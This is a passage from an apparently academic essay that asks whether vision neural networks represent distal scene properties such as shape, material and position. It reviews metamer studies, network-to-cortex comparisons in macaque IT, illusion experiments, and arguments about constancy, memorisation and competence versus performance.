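| Middle | 88% | 99% | 26% | 86% |
| Late | 12% | 99% | 64% | 89% |

The contrast between 12% and 64% is less informative than it looks, because the ordinary network's late-layer metamers hardly matched their target photographs. Tausani and colleagues measured a distance of 357 between these metamers and their targets, while two photographs of the same category were typically 385 apart. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 8 and 239.

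The generator also accounts for some of the higher score, because it has learned to produce natural-looking pictures. Tausani and colleagues observe that it strongly biases the search towards such pictures. Their images show that the network tolerates some changes that people also tolerate, but they can't show that it distinguishes a cup from static, because the generator rarely produces static.

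### Whether noise is a fair test

Feather and colleagues argue that the mismatch isn't an inevitable result of learning from photographs, because fairly modest changes in training or architecture made the metamers more recognisable. They accept part of the objection that responses to static are irrelevant for networks trained only on natural images. The networks have so many adjustable connections that training could produce many different systems that all fit the training images. It isn't surprising that such systems respond differently to images very unlike the training images.

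Feather and colleagues tried to make metamers look more natural by adding a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The metamers of an ordinary AlexNet became more recognisable, but less so than those of an adversarially trained one, and the network activity they produced tended to match the photograph's less closely. The researchers also object to such penalties in principle, because the results then depend on the penalty as well as the network.

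Nanda and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on this choice. When they rewarded natural-looking images, even the images from an ordinary ResNet-50 picked up some of the photograph's colours. When they rewarded images for looking unlike the photograph, people's agreement with every network, including the adversarially trained ones, fell to nearly zero. They recommend comparing networks without either reward. The high scores for adversarially trained networks therefore apply to the metamers that an unconstrained search tends to find, not to everything those networks treat as the same.

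The test's fairness depends on the claim being tested. It seems fair for the claim that a network models human vision, since a good model should not respond to static as people respond to bears. Failing the test is more informative than passing it because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a system that merely copied its input would pass, as its only metamers would be the photographs themselves.

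Metamers are a less direct test of constancy, because no change of lighting, distance or viewpoint turns a bear into static. A network could recognise the bear across all such changes and still have metamers that people can't recognise. But metamers do weaken one argument that a network represents objects. Schulte's defence of distal content relies on states that occur in response to many different patterns with only the object in common. If a late-layer state also occurs in response to static, its causes don't have an object in common. Someone who holds that training gives the state its function can reply that the state still represents a bear and misrepresents the static, but they need separate evidence that, on natural images, the state tracks the bear and not some pattern that usually accompanies it.

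## Comparing networks with primate visual cortex

People and monkeys recognise objects from many angles and distances, so a network that processed images as their brains do would probably represent objects too. Since 2014, neuroscientists have compared networks with brains by testing how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys. Most of these comparisons concern the ventral stream, a series of brain areas running from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Damage to the temporal lobe, where IT lies, severely impairs object recognition.

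### Predicting a neuron from a network

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 1,960 pictures, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes at 168 sites in IT recorded how often nearby neurons fired. Each picture showed one of 49 computer-modelled objects, such as a car, fruit or face, on an unrelated background at a random size, position and angle. Because a neuron's response to the same picture varies slightly, the researchers showed every picture 47 times and averaged the results.

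They then gave the same pictures to a network and recorded the activity of the units in one of its layers. For each site in IT, they looked for the weighted sum of unit activities that came closest to the recorded responses:

predicted response to picture *x* = *b* + Σ *wᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*),

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the activity of unit *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. They fitted the weights on 80% of the pictures and predicted the responses to the other 20%, because a sum with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost anything it has already seen. Both groups of pictures showed the same 49 objects, so the test required predictions for new poses and backgrounds but not for new objects.

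Neural predictivity is the share of the variation in neural responses that a network predicts in this way, after a correction for noise. Suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the recorded responses, and the recordings have a reliability of 0.81. Even a perfect model would then have an expected correlation of only √0.81, or 0.9. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 and squaring gives 44% of the explainable variance, compared with 36% without the correction.

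AlexNet and a similar network predicted IT responses about as well as neurons in V4, the previous stage of the pathway. No network explained all the explainable variance. The networks and V4 also seem to have explained partly different aspects of IT's responses. The two networks did well and badly at nearly the same IT sites, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation between V4 and one of the networks was only 0.48.

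In another test, a simple classifier identified the objects' categories about as accurately from the best network's activity as from activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, once the researchers equalised the noise and the number of measurements. Older models of the ventral stream did little better than chance. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks used mechanisms like the brain's.

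Later researchers often called networks the best available models of the ventral stream. Much of their evidence comes from Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and by whether they confuse the same objects as primates do. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues counted more than 200 networks on the leaderboard, but pointed out that its IT scores came from only five studies, which used three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of pictures. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, which put it in the top ten, but scored 0.245 on another, where it ranked below 110th.

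### Do better classifiers predict IT less well?

For several years, networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also predicted IT better, so ordinary engineering progress seemed likely to produce better models of the brain. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported that this trend had reversed on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reported that prediction peaked in networks with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, which explained roughly half the neural variance. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified photographs more accurately than people, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

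Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a decline. Earlier comparisons had mostly used networks that different teams had trained in different ways. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, so they could vary the size of the network and the number of pictures separately. They summarised the results in two curves, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations:

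neural score = 0.48 − 0.55/*C*^0.16

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4/*C*^0.06

A tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap between the neural score and its limit of 0.48. It closes only about 13% of the gap to a perfect behavioural score, but the behavioural score has no limit below that. Larger networks therefore became more like primates in which objects they confused, but hardly improved at predicting neural responses.

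A curve of this form can level off but can never fall, so the fit alone doesn't rule out a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly trained networks on ImageNet and a similar collection of about 1.5 million photographs, whereas many of the most accurate networks in the other studies had also learned from far larger collections. The extra data might explain the decline, although Linsley and colleagues found that neither training data, size nor architecture explained the differences among their more accurate networks. One of their examples looks more like a plateau, since a network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted IT as well as one with 84.9%.

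Both groups found that making current networks larger doesn't produce better models of IT, so their disagreement has limited bearing on the comparison with cortex. The score also distinguishes poorly between designs. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that a range of architectures predicted responses in human IT equally well after training and fitting to the data.

### Which parts of the picture matter

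Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that accurate networks have become worse models because they use different parts of the picture than people do. They compared networks with data from ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the regions of a photograph that they think would help a network recognise the object. They calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would affect each network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, accounting for about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

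However, the human maps show what people believed was important, while the network's map shows its sensitivity to tiny changes. Adversarial training directly alters that sensitivity, so the robust network may have ranked first partly because of how the researchers made the maps.

The 2023 study recorded from neurons in monkeys as they saw each picture in many positions relative to their gaze, so the researchers could map which parts of the picture made the neurons fire. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that usually go with faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons responded strongly to the background. This is more direct evidence of a mismatch, but each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the neurons came from areas that specialise in faces.

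Linsley and colleagues then retrained six networks, adding a penalty when their sensitivity maps differed from the ClickMe maps. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the 135 others. The architectures were evidently capable of a closer match than ordinary training had produced. But a network that relies on a dog's face instead of the grass behind it could still be using only the texture of the fur.

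### Predicting the network from the neurons

Neural predictivity can be high even if most of a network's units respond unlike neurons in the brain. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 200 respond as IT neurons do and 800 respond to fine patterns that no neuron detects. The fitting procedure can give those 800 a weight of zero and still predict every neuron perfectly. If researchers instead try to predict each unit from the neurons, they succeed for only 200 units, so the average score is 20%.

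In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Muzellec and Kar tested the reverse direction, predicting network units from recordings in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Networks that explained about half the variance in IT often had many units that the recordings could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's gave similar scores in both directions. They concluded that networks contain information that IT lacks or does not make available in a usable form. Their *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) adds that the units best predicted from IT were also better at predicting which objects people and macaques could tell apart.

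Some of the asymmetry may come from the small number of recorded neurons. A layer can have many thousands of units, and a few hundred recording sites may miss neurons that would have predicted those units' activity. The comparison between monkeys doesn't remove this problem if both samples of neurons are small.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the reverse score also depends on how a network spreads its information. They trained a ResNet-50 without labels and added a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer independent patterns. The neurons then predicted 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%, but the network predicted the neurons less well than before. The penalty had made the network easier to predict but not a better model of the neurons, so a high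 reverse score is good evidence of similarity only if the forward score is also high.

Reverse predictivity reveals a part of the network that the usual score doesn't measure. That part might include the fragile patterns behind adversarial perturbations, since Muzellec and Kar found that adversarial robustness affects the reverse score. It might also include useful information about the scene that IT doesn't carry, and the reverse score doesn't distinguish this information from the fragile patterns.

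### Can different features give the same predictions?

Bowers and colleagues object to judging how similar networks are to the brain by how well they predict neural responses. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in different ways. Likewise, a network could predict responses in inferior temporal cortex well by using features that neurons do not use. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so units that respond to the texture of cats might predict the activity of neurons that respond to their shape.

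Their main demonstration used pictures with a small patch of pixels added. The position of the patch revealed the object's category, and a network learned to classify the pictures by the patch alone. The researchers then compared the network with macaque IT using representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, first in the network and then in the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. For some placements of the patches, this network matched IT as well as one trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures.

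The demonstration is somewhat artificial, because the match was close only when the distances between patches followed the differences between categories in IT. Bowers and colleagues also describe unpublished tests using neural predictivity, in which the patches raised the score sharply wherever they were placed. This is probably because IT neurons respond differently to cars and faces, so anything that reveals the category helps to predict their responses.

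Language models provide a less artificial example. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) reports that, in tests with 1,000 captioned photographs, models trained only on text predicted responses in the visual cortex of both people and macaques. Macaques have no language, so the result can't mean that their visual cortex is organised like a language model. A caption and a neuron's response can both depend on whether a dog is present and have nothing else in common. Because captions contain no pixels, the result does suggest that the neurons' responses vary with the contents of the scene. But those contents are also correlated with particular textures and colours, so the neurons may be responding to those instead.

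One reasonable reply to Bowers and colleagues is that the scores aren't arbitrary, since Cadieu and colleagues found that older models of the ventral stream were much less similar to IT than the networks were. Another is that the objects in their pictures had unrelated backgrounds, so a network couldn't do well by linking cows with grass. But each object kept its own surface and shape, so the pictures can't show whether surface or shape produced the match.

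Another reply concerns the flexibility of the fitted weights. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing a network with a brain as one would compare two brains. Matching neurons one to one is too strict even for two people, because one person's cortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's. Thobani and colleagues look for the narrowest set of mathematical transformations that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use that set to predict the brain's responses from the network's, and the reverse.

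The researchers first tried this on copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Ordinary weighted sums predicted one copy from another only moderately well, because the last operation in each layer is nonlinear. A transformation that undid this operation, applied a weighted sum and then repeated the operation was more accurate and better at telling one layer from another. They report that in mice and people, too, a transformation can predict responses accurately while separating different brain areas. These results answer the concern that any accurate method must be too flexible to tell systems apart. But a method can distinguish V4 from IT without showing whether either area responds to shape or texture.

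Two other findings suggest that networks with high scores can still differ from human vision in important ways. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* found no connection between a network's Brain-Score and how well its description of textures matched human perception. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compared units that respond selectively to categories such as faces with the corresponding areas of the human brain. The median correlation between responses was 0.71 between people, but only 0.56 between people and networks.

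Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that change one property of a picture at a time. They also doubt that training on labels is enough to produce human-like vision. In their view, human vision relies on assumptions to recover objects from the retinal image, and a network may never need those assumptions to name photographs.

### Objects and their scrambled parts

The brain areas that respond to objects may themselves represent less than people perceive. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) made pictures that kept an object's complex features but scrambled their arrangement. People could easily pick out the real object from among the scrambled versions. The researchers then tried to make the same choice using only brain scans of the object areas, but the responses there distinguished the pictures poorly.

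The scans average the activity of many neurons, so they may have hidden some that respond to the arrangement. But the brain can't simply lack the information, because the participants saw the difference. In his dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh suggests that the visual cortex supplies a large set of complex features, which attention and task demands then select and combine.

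Recordings from monkeys give mixed results. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes an experiment that varied the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects separately and found a texture bias in macaque cortex. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a search for pictures that made neurons fire strongly. The search used two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce objects, and the object generator did progressively better in later areas of the ventral stream. The generators also differed in design and training, which may account for some of the effect.

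If object areas are partly insensitive to arrangement, a network could match them very closely and still confuse an object with its scrambled parts. A network that relies more on arrangement might match them less well but be closer to human perception. The EVA family may be an example. EVA-CLIP came close to the human score on visual anagrams, which require a network to use the arrangement of patches, while the related EVA-02 predicts IT poorly.

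### A shift in perceived position

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used an illusion to separate what people perceive from what is in the image. After someone watches stripes drift left or right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly shifted in the opposite direction.

Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes while looking at a fixed point. They then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion, and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion.

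The researchers also recorded from IT in macaques. They trained a linear readout to predict an object's position from the neurons' responses without any stripes beforehand, and then applied it unchanged to responses after the stripes. The predicted position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. After leftward motion, it shifted 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not statistically significant. The neurons might have drifted somewhat to the left for an unrelated reason, but such a drift would affect both conditions equally and cancel out in the difference between them:

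| Source of the position estimate | Position after leftward motion minus position after rightward motion |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Readout from macaque IT | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback | −0.002° |
| Five image networks with simulated adaptation | −0.0002° to 0.002° |

An ordinary image network always gives the same output for the same pixels, so it could not have shown the illusion. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the units of five such networks respond less over time, as the neurons had done while the stripes were shown, but this did not produce the shift. SlowFast and ConvRNN are a fairer test because they process a sequence of frames, yet even SlowFast's shift was about a seventeenth of the human shift.

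The researchers produced the shift in image networks by applying the changes they had measured in IT to the networks' activity. This shows that the networks' features can represent a shifted position, but it doesn't explain how a network would come to produce the shift by itself.

The match between IT and perception is good but indirect. People reported what they saw, but the monkeys only watched, so nobody knows how large the illusion was for those monkeys. The readout also became less consistent after the stripes, whereas people's answers did not.

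### What it means for the signal to be wrong

The object stayed in the same place on the screen and, because observers kept their eyes still, on the retina. The perceived position therefore differed from both the true position and the position in the image. A signal that copied only the retinal position would not have moved.

If the IT signal is perceptual in Burge's sense and represents where the object is, then its accuracy condition is that the object is there, and the stripes made it inaccurate. This description is natural because the signal normally follows the object's position and, after the stripes, shifted in the same direction as people's reports.

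But the error doesn't show that the signal represents the object's position in the room. It could equally represent the object's position on the retina inaccurately, since both positions changed together in the ordinary pictures and stayed fixed in the illusion. Researchers could test this by having the monkeys look at different points while the object stayed in place, which would change only its retinal position. If the signal represents position in the room, it should stay roughly the same.

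The networks still represented the object's position, even though they didn't show the illusion. The position read from them stayed the same when the stripes appeared, as it should in an accurate system. Before any stripes appeared, the object's horizontal position could be read more accurately from VGG-16 than from IT (a correlation with the true position of 0.84, against about 0.60). The experiment is good evidence that these networks differ from primate vision, but it isn't evidence that they fail to represent distal properties.

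Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, ran a test that comes closer to constancy. They trained classifiers to tell which way an object was moving from the activity of either macaque IT or video networks. They then replaced everything in the videos with random dots that moved as the object had, which removed its shape and texture. The IT classifier still worked well, but the network classifiers fell to chance.

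IT therefore responded to a direction of motion in much the same way when the moving stimulus looked completely different, but the networks did not. The random dots were very unlike the networks' training videos, which could explain part of their failure. The direction of motion was also present in the image, so the test shows more about whether a system tolerates a change in appearance than about whether it can recover something the image leaves ambiguous. A harder test would use objects that move differently in depth but produce similar motion in the image.

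### How IT responds to rotation

A visual system could recognise an object and keep track of its orientation by using an equivariant code, in which rotating the object changes the neural activity predictably. An invariant code stays the same when the object turns, so it contains no information about the rotation.

Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, looked for an equivariant code in IT. They recorded one macaque's responses to images of 20 objects, each drawn from 50 viewpoints. For each object, they searched for a three-dimensional summary of the neural activity in which the responses to different views were related by the same rotations as the views themselves.

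The best summary of responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicted one view from another better than chance, but no better than a similar summary of a late layer of AlexNet. Earlier layers of AlexNet and even the raw pixels made better predictions than IT. In a separate test on a range of networks, a readout trained on some objects could predict their viewpoint, but not the viewpoint of a new object.

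The study used only 29 neurons from one animal, so it can't rule out a better rotation code elsewhere in IT. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest looking in areas that receive IT's output. If they are right, a perfect model of IT might recognise an object in every pose, but it would still lack something that people use to see how the object is oriented.

### When likeness to cortex would be evidence

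A network can resemble IT closely overall for reasons unrelated to constancy. Suppose half the variance in a neuron's responses reflects an object's category, and a tenth reflects its real size, independent of its size in the image. A network that captures only category would score 50% and rank far higher on the leaderboard than one that captures only real size, which would score 10%. Yet only the second network shares the neuron's size constancy.

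Neural predictivity would be more useful if it were measured on pictures that separate the image from the scene, such as the tilted coin and the upright oval token, which project the same ellipse. Researchers would first check whether neurons' responses to the tilted coin are closer to their responses to an upright coin than to their responses to the token. If so, they could fit a network to the neurons' responses to other pictures and test whether it predicts this pattern. Success would show that the network shares the part of the neural response that depends on the object's real shape.

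Even then, giving the network the same pictures and examining its answers would test its constancy more directly. The neural comparison would mainly help show whether the network achieves constancy in a similar way to primates.

A network's poor match with inferotemporal (IT) cortex is weak evidence against distal representation, because a system can represent objects without resembling a primate brain. On Burge's account, bees and spiders perceive, though neither has an IT cortex. His criterion of constancy can also apply to a network whose unit activity can't be predicted from monkey neurons.

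## What the cases share and where they differ

To test a network for a constancy, an experimenter has to separate a property of the scene from the image pattern that usually goes with it, as comparing the tilted coin with the upright oval token does. Most well-known experiments on vision networks separated other things, such as one image pattern from another.

In the table, "absence" means that networks represent nothing distal. "Narrower constancy" means that they have constancies, but with a smaller range than people's. "Other property" means that they track a real property that people don't rely on.

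| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Image pattern separated from scene property? | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outline with elephant skin | Texture | Outline | No, one image pattern from another | Other property or absence |
| Two animals made from the same patches | Arrangement | Patches | No, the arrangement is also in the image | None, though the best networks clearly use more than local patches |
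| Slant from polka dots | Slant, field of view, fold | Kind of surface pattern | Yes | Absence for most models' answers, narrower constancy for a model trained on the task |
| Matching materials | Lighting, object shape | Material | Mostly | Narrower constancy |
| Shape bias in larger networks | Training, size, architecture | Test images | No | None |
| Unusual poses | Rotation | Solid shape | Mostly | Narrower constancy, or absence if the network only stores views |
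| Perturbed pictures with new labels | Faint patterns, labels | Visible content | No | Other property or absence |
| Same objects, two cameras | Camera | Objects, angle of view | Partly, since the layout of the image stays the same | None |
| Perturbed pictures shown to people | Perturbation | Object, view | Partly, since no ordinary change in the scene produces the perturbation | None |
| Metamers | Nearly the whole image | Activity in one layer | Partly, since static shows no rival object | Absence, weakly |
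| Position after moving stripes | Earlier motion | Position on the screen and retina | No | None |

Only the experiments on slant, materials and poses come close to the required separation. Their results range from almost complete failure to nearly human accuracy, depending on the model.

### The argument for absence

The case that networks represent nothing distal can be set out in three steps:

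1. A system represents a distal property only if it has a constancy for that property.
2. When an image pattern and a scene property come apart, vision networks follow the image pattern.
3. Therefore, vision networks represent nothing distal.

The first premise is Burge's threshold, which he also defends in his book *Origins of Objectivity*. If the premise requires Green's strong constancy, it is too easy to use against networks, because an ordinary classifier can't express comparisons and would fail without any experiment. The argument is more interesting if the premise requires only weak constancy.

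Ganson and colleagues doubt that perception requires constancy, because they think distance perception needs none. They also doubt that constancy is sufficient for perception in Burge's sense. Their example is the fruit fly, which turns in the direction that its surroundings move. When the fly itself turns, its surroundings appear to move the other way. If it couldn't tell this apparent motion from real motion, it would counteract every turn it started and be unable to turn. The fly can avoid this by taking its own motor signals into account, without making assumptions about the world. It then has a constancy for direction, yet Burge describes similar cases as computation without representation.

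Ganson and colleagues contrast Burge's view with Dretske's, on which learning matters more. A bacterium swims away from places that are too cold because the temperature sets off a series of chemical reactions. It would swim in the same way even if its internal states no longer indicated cold. But a rat that has learned to find food near white walls pursues them only because it has found food there, and it would stop if the food no longer appeared.

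Like the rat, a trained network wouldn't answer "teapot" to a certain pattern if that pattern had never predicted the label in training. But once researchers fix its connections, it is like the bacterium and will go on giving that answer even if the pattern no longer has anything to do with teapots. Dretske's view might therefore allow a network to have representations without constancies. Rejecting the first premise removes one argument against distal representation, but it doesn't show that the network's representations are distal, because training on labels reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, whether it comes from the teapot or the tablecloth.

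The second premise fits some results well, but it is false as a general claim. Inception-v3 correctly named only about 3% of randomly posed objects, and chat models' answers about dotted surfaces were almost unrelated to the true slant. But Qwen3.8-27B matched materials under new lighting about as well as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised nearly every rotated object. The premise also does not apply to the cue conflict images, because they set one image pattern against another.

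The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. If a network's responses depend on the image rather than the object's actual shape in every test of shape, the network may lack only shape constancy. Showing that it represents no properties of the scene would require similar failures for size, distance, material and every other scene property it might track.

A more careful argument that networks represent only images would appeal to simplicity. Wide coverage of image patterns in training might explain every success so far, and it also predicts many of the failures, which are most common on pictures unlike those used in training. Metamers also show that a network can respond as it does to a bear when the picture contains nothing like one. If coverage explains all this, crediting the network with constancies adds nothing to the explanation, and the burden of proof lies with anyone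 who claims it has them. This argument is strong for the networks of 2018. For newer models, it depends on whether coverage explains their successes, which existing tests can't settle.

### A narrow constancy or a store of cases

Defenders of narrower constancy have some evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation. Networks recognise objects in new photographs, and some of their limits are easier to describe in terms of the scene than of pixels. For example, Qwen3.8-27B did better with a new lamp than with a new object shape.

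Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* gives a plausible account of how constancies could develop. It argues that convolutional networks convert images, layer by layer, into forms that are increasingly tolerant of "nuisance variation", such as differences in an object's position or pose. His survey *Deep Learning* gives a simple example in which one filter responds to vertical lines and another to horizontal ones. A pooling unit passes on whichever response is stronger, so the next layer receives a signal that a line is present, whatever its orientation.

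This kind of pooling makes a network more tolerant by discarding information, in this case the line's orientation. People seem to separate the shape from the view, but a network could therefore tolerate many changes of view without doing so.

A critic can go further and say that a narrow constancy is only a store of memorised cases. Networks have room for such a store. *Deep Learning* cites 2016 work showing that deep networks can learn very large training sets even when the labels are random or the pictures are noise. No rule connects a random label with its picture, so the networks had to memorise the pairs.

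Poldrack's point, that there are too many possible pictures to memorise, answers only the crudest version of this objection. A store of labelled pictures can also handle new ones by giving each the label of the most similar picture it contains. Success on new photographs is therefore not enough to answer the objection, because most of them resemble some photograph in a large training set.

A better test would withhold some combinations of viewing conditions from within the training range. Researchers could photograph round and oval discs at ten tilts, at ten distances and under ten lamps, which makes 1,000 combinations for each disc. They would train a network on 200 of these, chosen so that every tilt, distance and lamp appears, and test it on the other 800. The hardest test pictures would be those whose closest match in the training set shows the wrong shape, such as a tilted round disc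 that closely resembles an upright oval one. A system that compares pixels with stored pictures should classify that disc as oval, while a network with shape constancy should classify it as round, as long as the picture contains enough evidence of the tilt.

If the network's internal measure of similarity groups the tilted round disc with other round discs, and keeps doing so in new combinations, then the measure itself has the constancy. The critic might still call the network a store of cases, compared by this measure rather than by their pixels, but that would no longer be an alternative explanation.

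This design also meets a requirement from theories of content. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system could cope with changes of lighting but whose ancestors lived under constant light. The same pattern of light always accompanied the surface colour, so natural selection could not have favoured responding to either one over the other. If training gives a network's states their functions, a network trained under one lamp has the same problem. It might succeed under a new lamp, but its training would not make its states about the surface. Varying the lamps in training deals with this problem, and holding some combinations out of training makes memorisation a poor explanation of success.

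None of the experiments trained a network on some combinations of factors and then tested it on combinations it had not seen. The dotted surfaces had 200 combinations of slant, field of view and fold, so researchers could have trained Qwen on 160 and tested it on the other 40. Abbas and Deny came a little closer. They found that the separate effects of turning and resizing objects mostly predicted how well networks did when both changed. A network that stored each combination separately should probably have done worse. This is weak evidence, since the networks' training pictures already included many combinations of size and pose.

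Dretske's point about animals that keep learning new cues suggests a different test. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound and then learns to detect them by smell. A network with fixed connections can't add cues this way, but a chat model may be able to, since it can learn a new category from examples in its prompt. Researchers could teach such a model an unfamiliar cue to tilt and see whether its judgements of shape also improve.

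### Performance and competence

A network may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with what it represents. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies to this problem a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. English speakers, for example, get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

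Developmental psychologists use the distinction to interpret failures. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Other failures persist when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in linguistic competence.

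Firestone recommends three kinds of adjustment when comparing people and networks: giving networks human limitations, giving people the limitations of networks, and choosing suitable stimuli for each. Limiting people's viewing time is an example of the second. When people saw rotated objects only briefly, they lost most of their lead over vision networks. They still made different mistakes from the networks, so limited time doesn't explain the whole difference. An ordinary network also has a built-in limit on processing steps. If recovering the shape of an upturned chair takes more steps than the network has, the network lacks the competence to do it, not just the time.

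Answer options matter too, because a classifier's answer must come from a fixed list. Firestone observes that one person might describe Michelangelo's *David* as "man" and another as "marble" without seeing it differently. A network's answer "elephant" could likewise reflect which property it reports, not how it represents the image. There is some support for this in AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose inner layers contained much more shape information than their final answers showed.

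Sensors also differ. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, whereas a network receives every pixel at full resolution. This may explain some of people's resistance to perturbations, but it can't explain networks' trouble with large rotations, which both sensors register clearly.

The choice of stimuli can create a false difference between people and networks even when everything else is equal. In an experiment that Firestone describes, people recognised small pieces of photographs until the pieces shrank past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapsed. Networks shown the same pieces got worse only gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects by a fundamentally different process. But the experimenters had selected the pieces for people. When other researchers selected pieces for a network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

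Firestone's treatment of shape bias is less convincing. He notes that networks trained on repainted photographs classify by shape, and concludes that ordinary networks could have done so but that their training never required it. But retraining changes a network's connections, so this result shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, not that the original network already could. By Firestone's own standard, an English speaker who has never studied Mandarin lacks competence in it, even though they could learn it. Decoding an object's shape from an unchanged network is better evidence of hidden competence.

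He accepts that one failure goes deeper. In tests published in 2018, nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. Differences in viewing time, answer options and sensors can't explain this failure. It suggests those networks lacked an ability needed for strong constancy, although they might have had weak constancy for each shape separately. The finding doesn't extend to all artificial networks, because several chat models can match three-dimensional shapes across different views and surfaces far more often than chance.

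Buckner warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* against "anthropofabulation", which means judging other systems by an inflated idea of human ability. People matched materials correctly only about 80% of the time in the hardest comparisons, so a network that falls short of 100% may still have whatever constancy people have. But such allowances must have a limit, because if every failure counts as a problem of performance, no result could count against a network's competence.

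### Whether human constancy also follows the image

Human constancy may itself depend on following a pattern in the image. In Balthazar's example, a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it sits beside a grey one that reflects half. Under light of strength 6, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the light is halved, the eye receives 3 and 1.5. The ratio is still 2 to 1, so a visual system that responds to the ratio and treats the brighter surface as white will give the same answer both times.

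Something similar may happen with colour. The eye's cone cells respond to different ranges of wavelengths, and the visual system could in principle use the ratios of their responses to different surfaces to determine how the colours are related despite a change of lighting. Researchers call such ratios proximal invariants, because they are features of the stimulation that stay the same while others change. If human constancy consists in responding to these invariants, a defender of networks can say that people also respond to the image, but to different features of it.

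Under uneven light, the ratio of the light reaching the eye from two surfaces no longer matches the ratio of their reflectances. If light of strength 3 falls on the white surface and light of strength 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey. A system that relies on the ratio will see the grey surface as white. People sometimes experience this kind of illusion too, but they can also use shadows, edges and the layout of the room to work out where the light falls.

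Balthazar argues that Schulte's preference for the least disjunctive cause doesn't favour the surface over the ratio. Being the brightest region in view isn't a disjunctive property, he says, and the surface's tendency to reflect light may be the more disjunctive of the two, since many different physical mechanisms can produce it. He still takes it as a fact that visual experiences generally represent distal properties, so he concludes that Schulte's theory fails to explain this, not that people see only ratios.

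The objection changes how we should describe the difference between people and networks, but doesn't remove it. Every visual system responds to some feature of its input, however complicated, so "following the image" in this broad sense can't be a fault. The useful comparison is how well the feature a system follows tracks a property of the scene, and under which changes. When the light dims evenly, the ratio still tracks surface colour, but the amount of light from one surface does not. As a coin moves away, the width of its ellipse doesn't track the coin's real width, but the ellipse's width combined with distance cues does.

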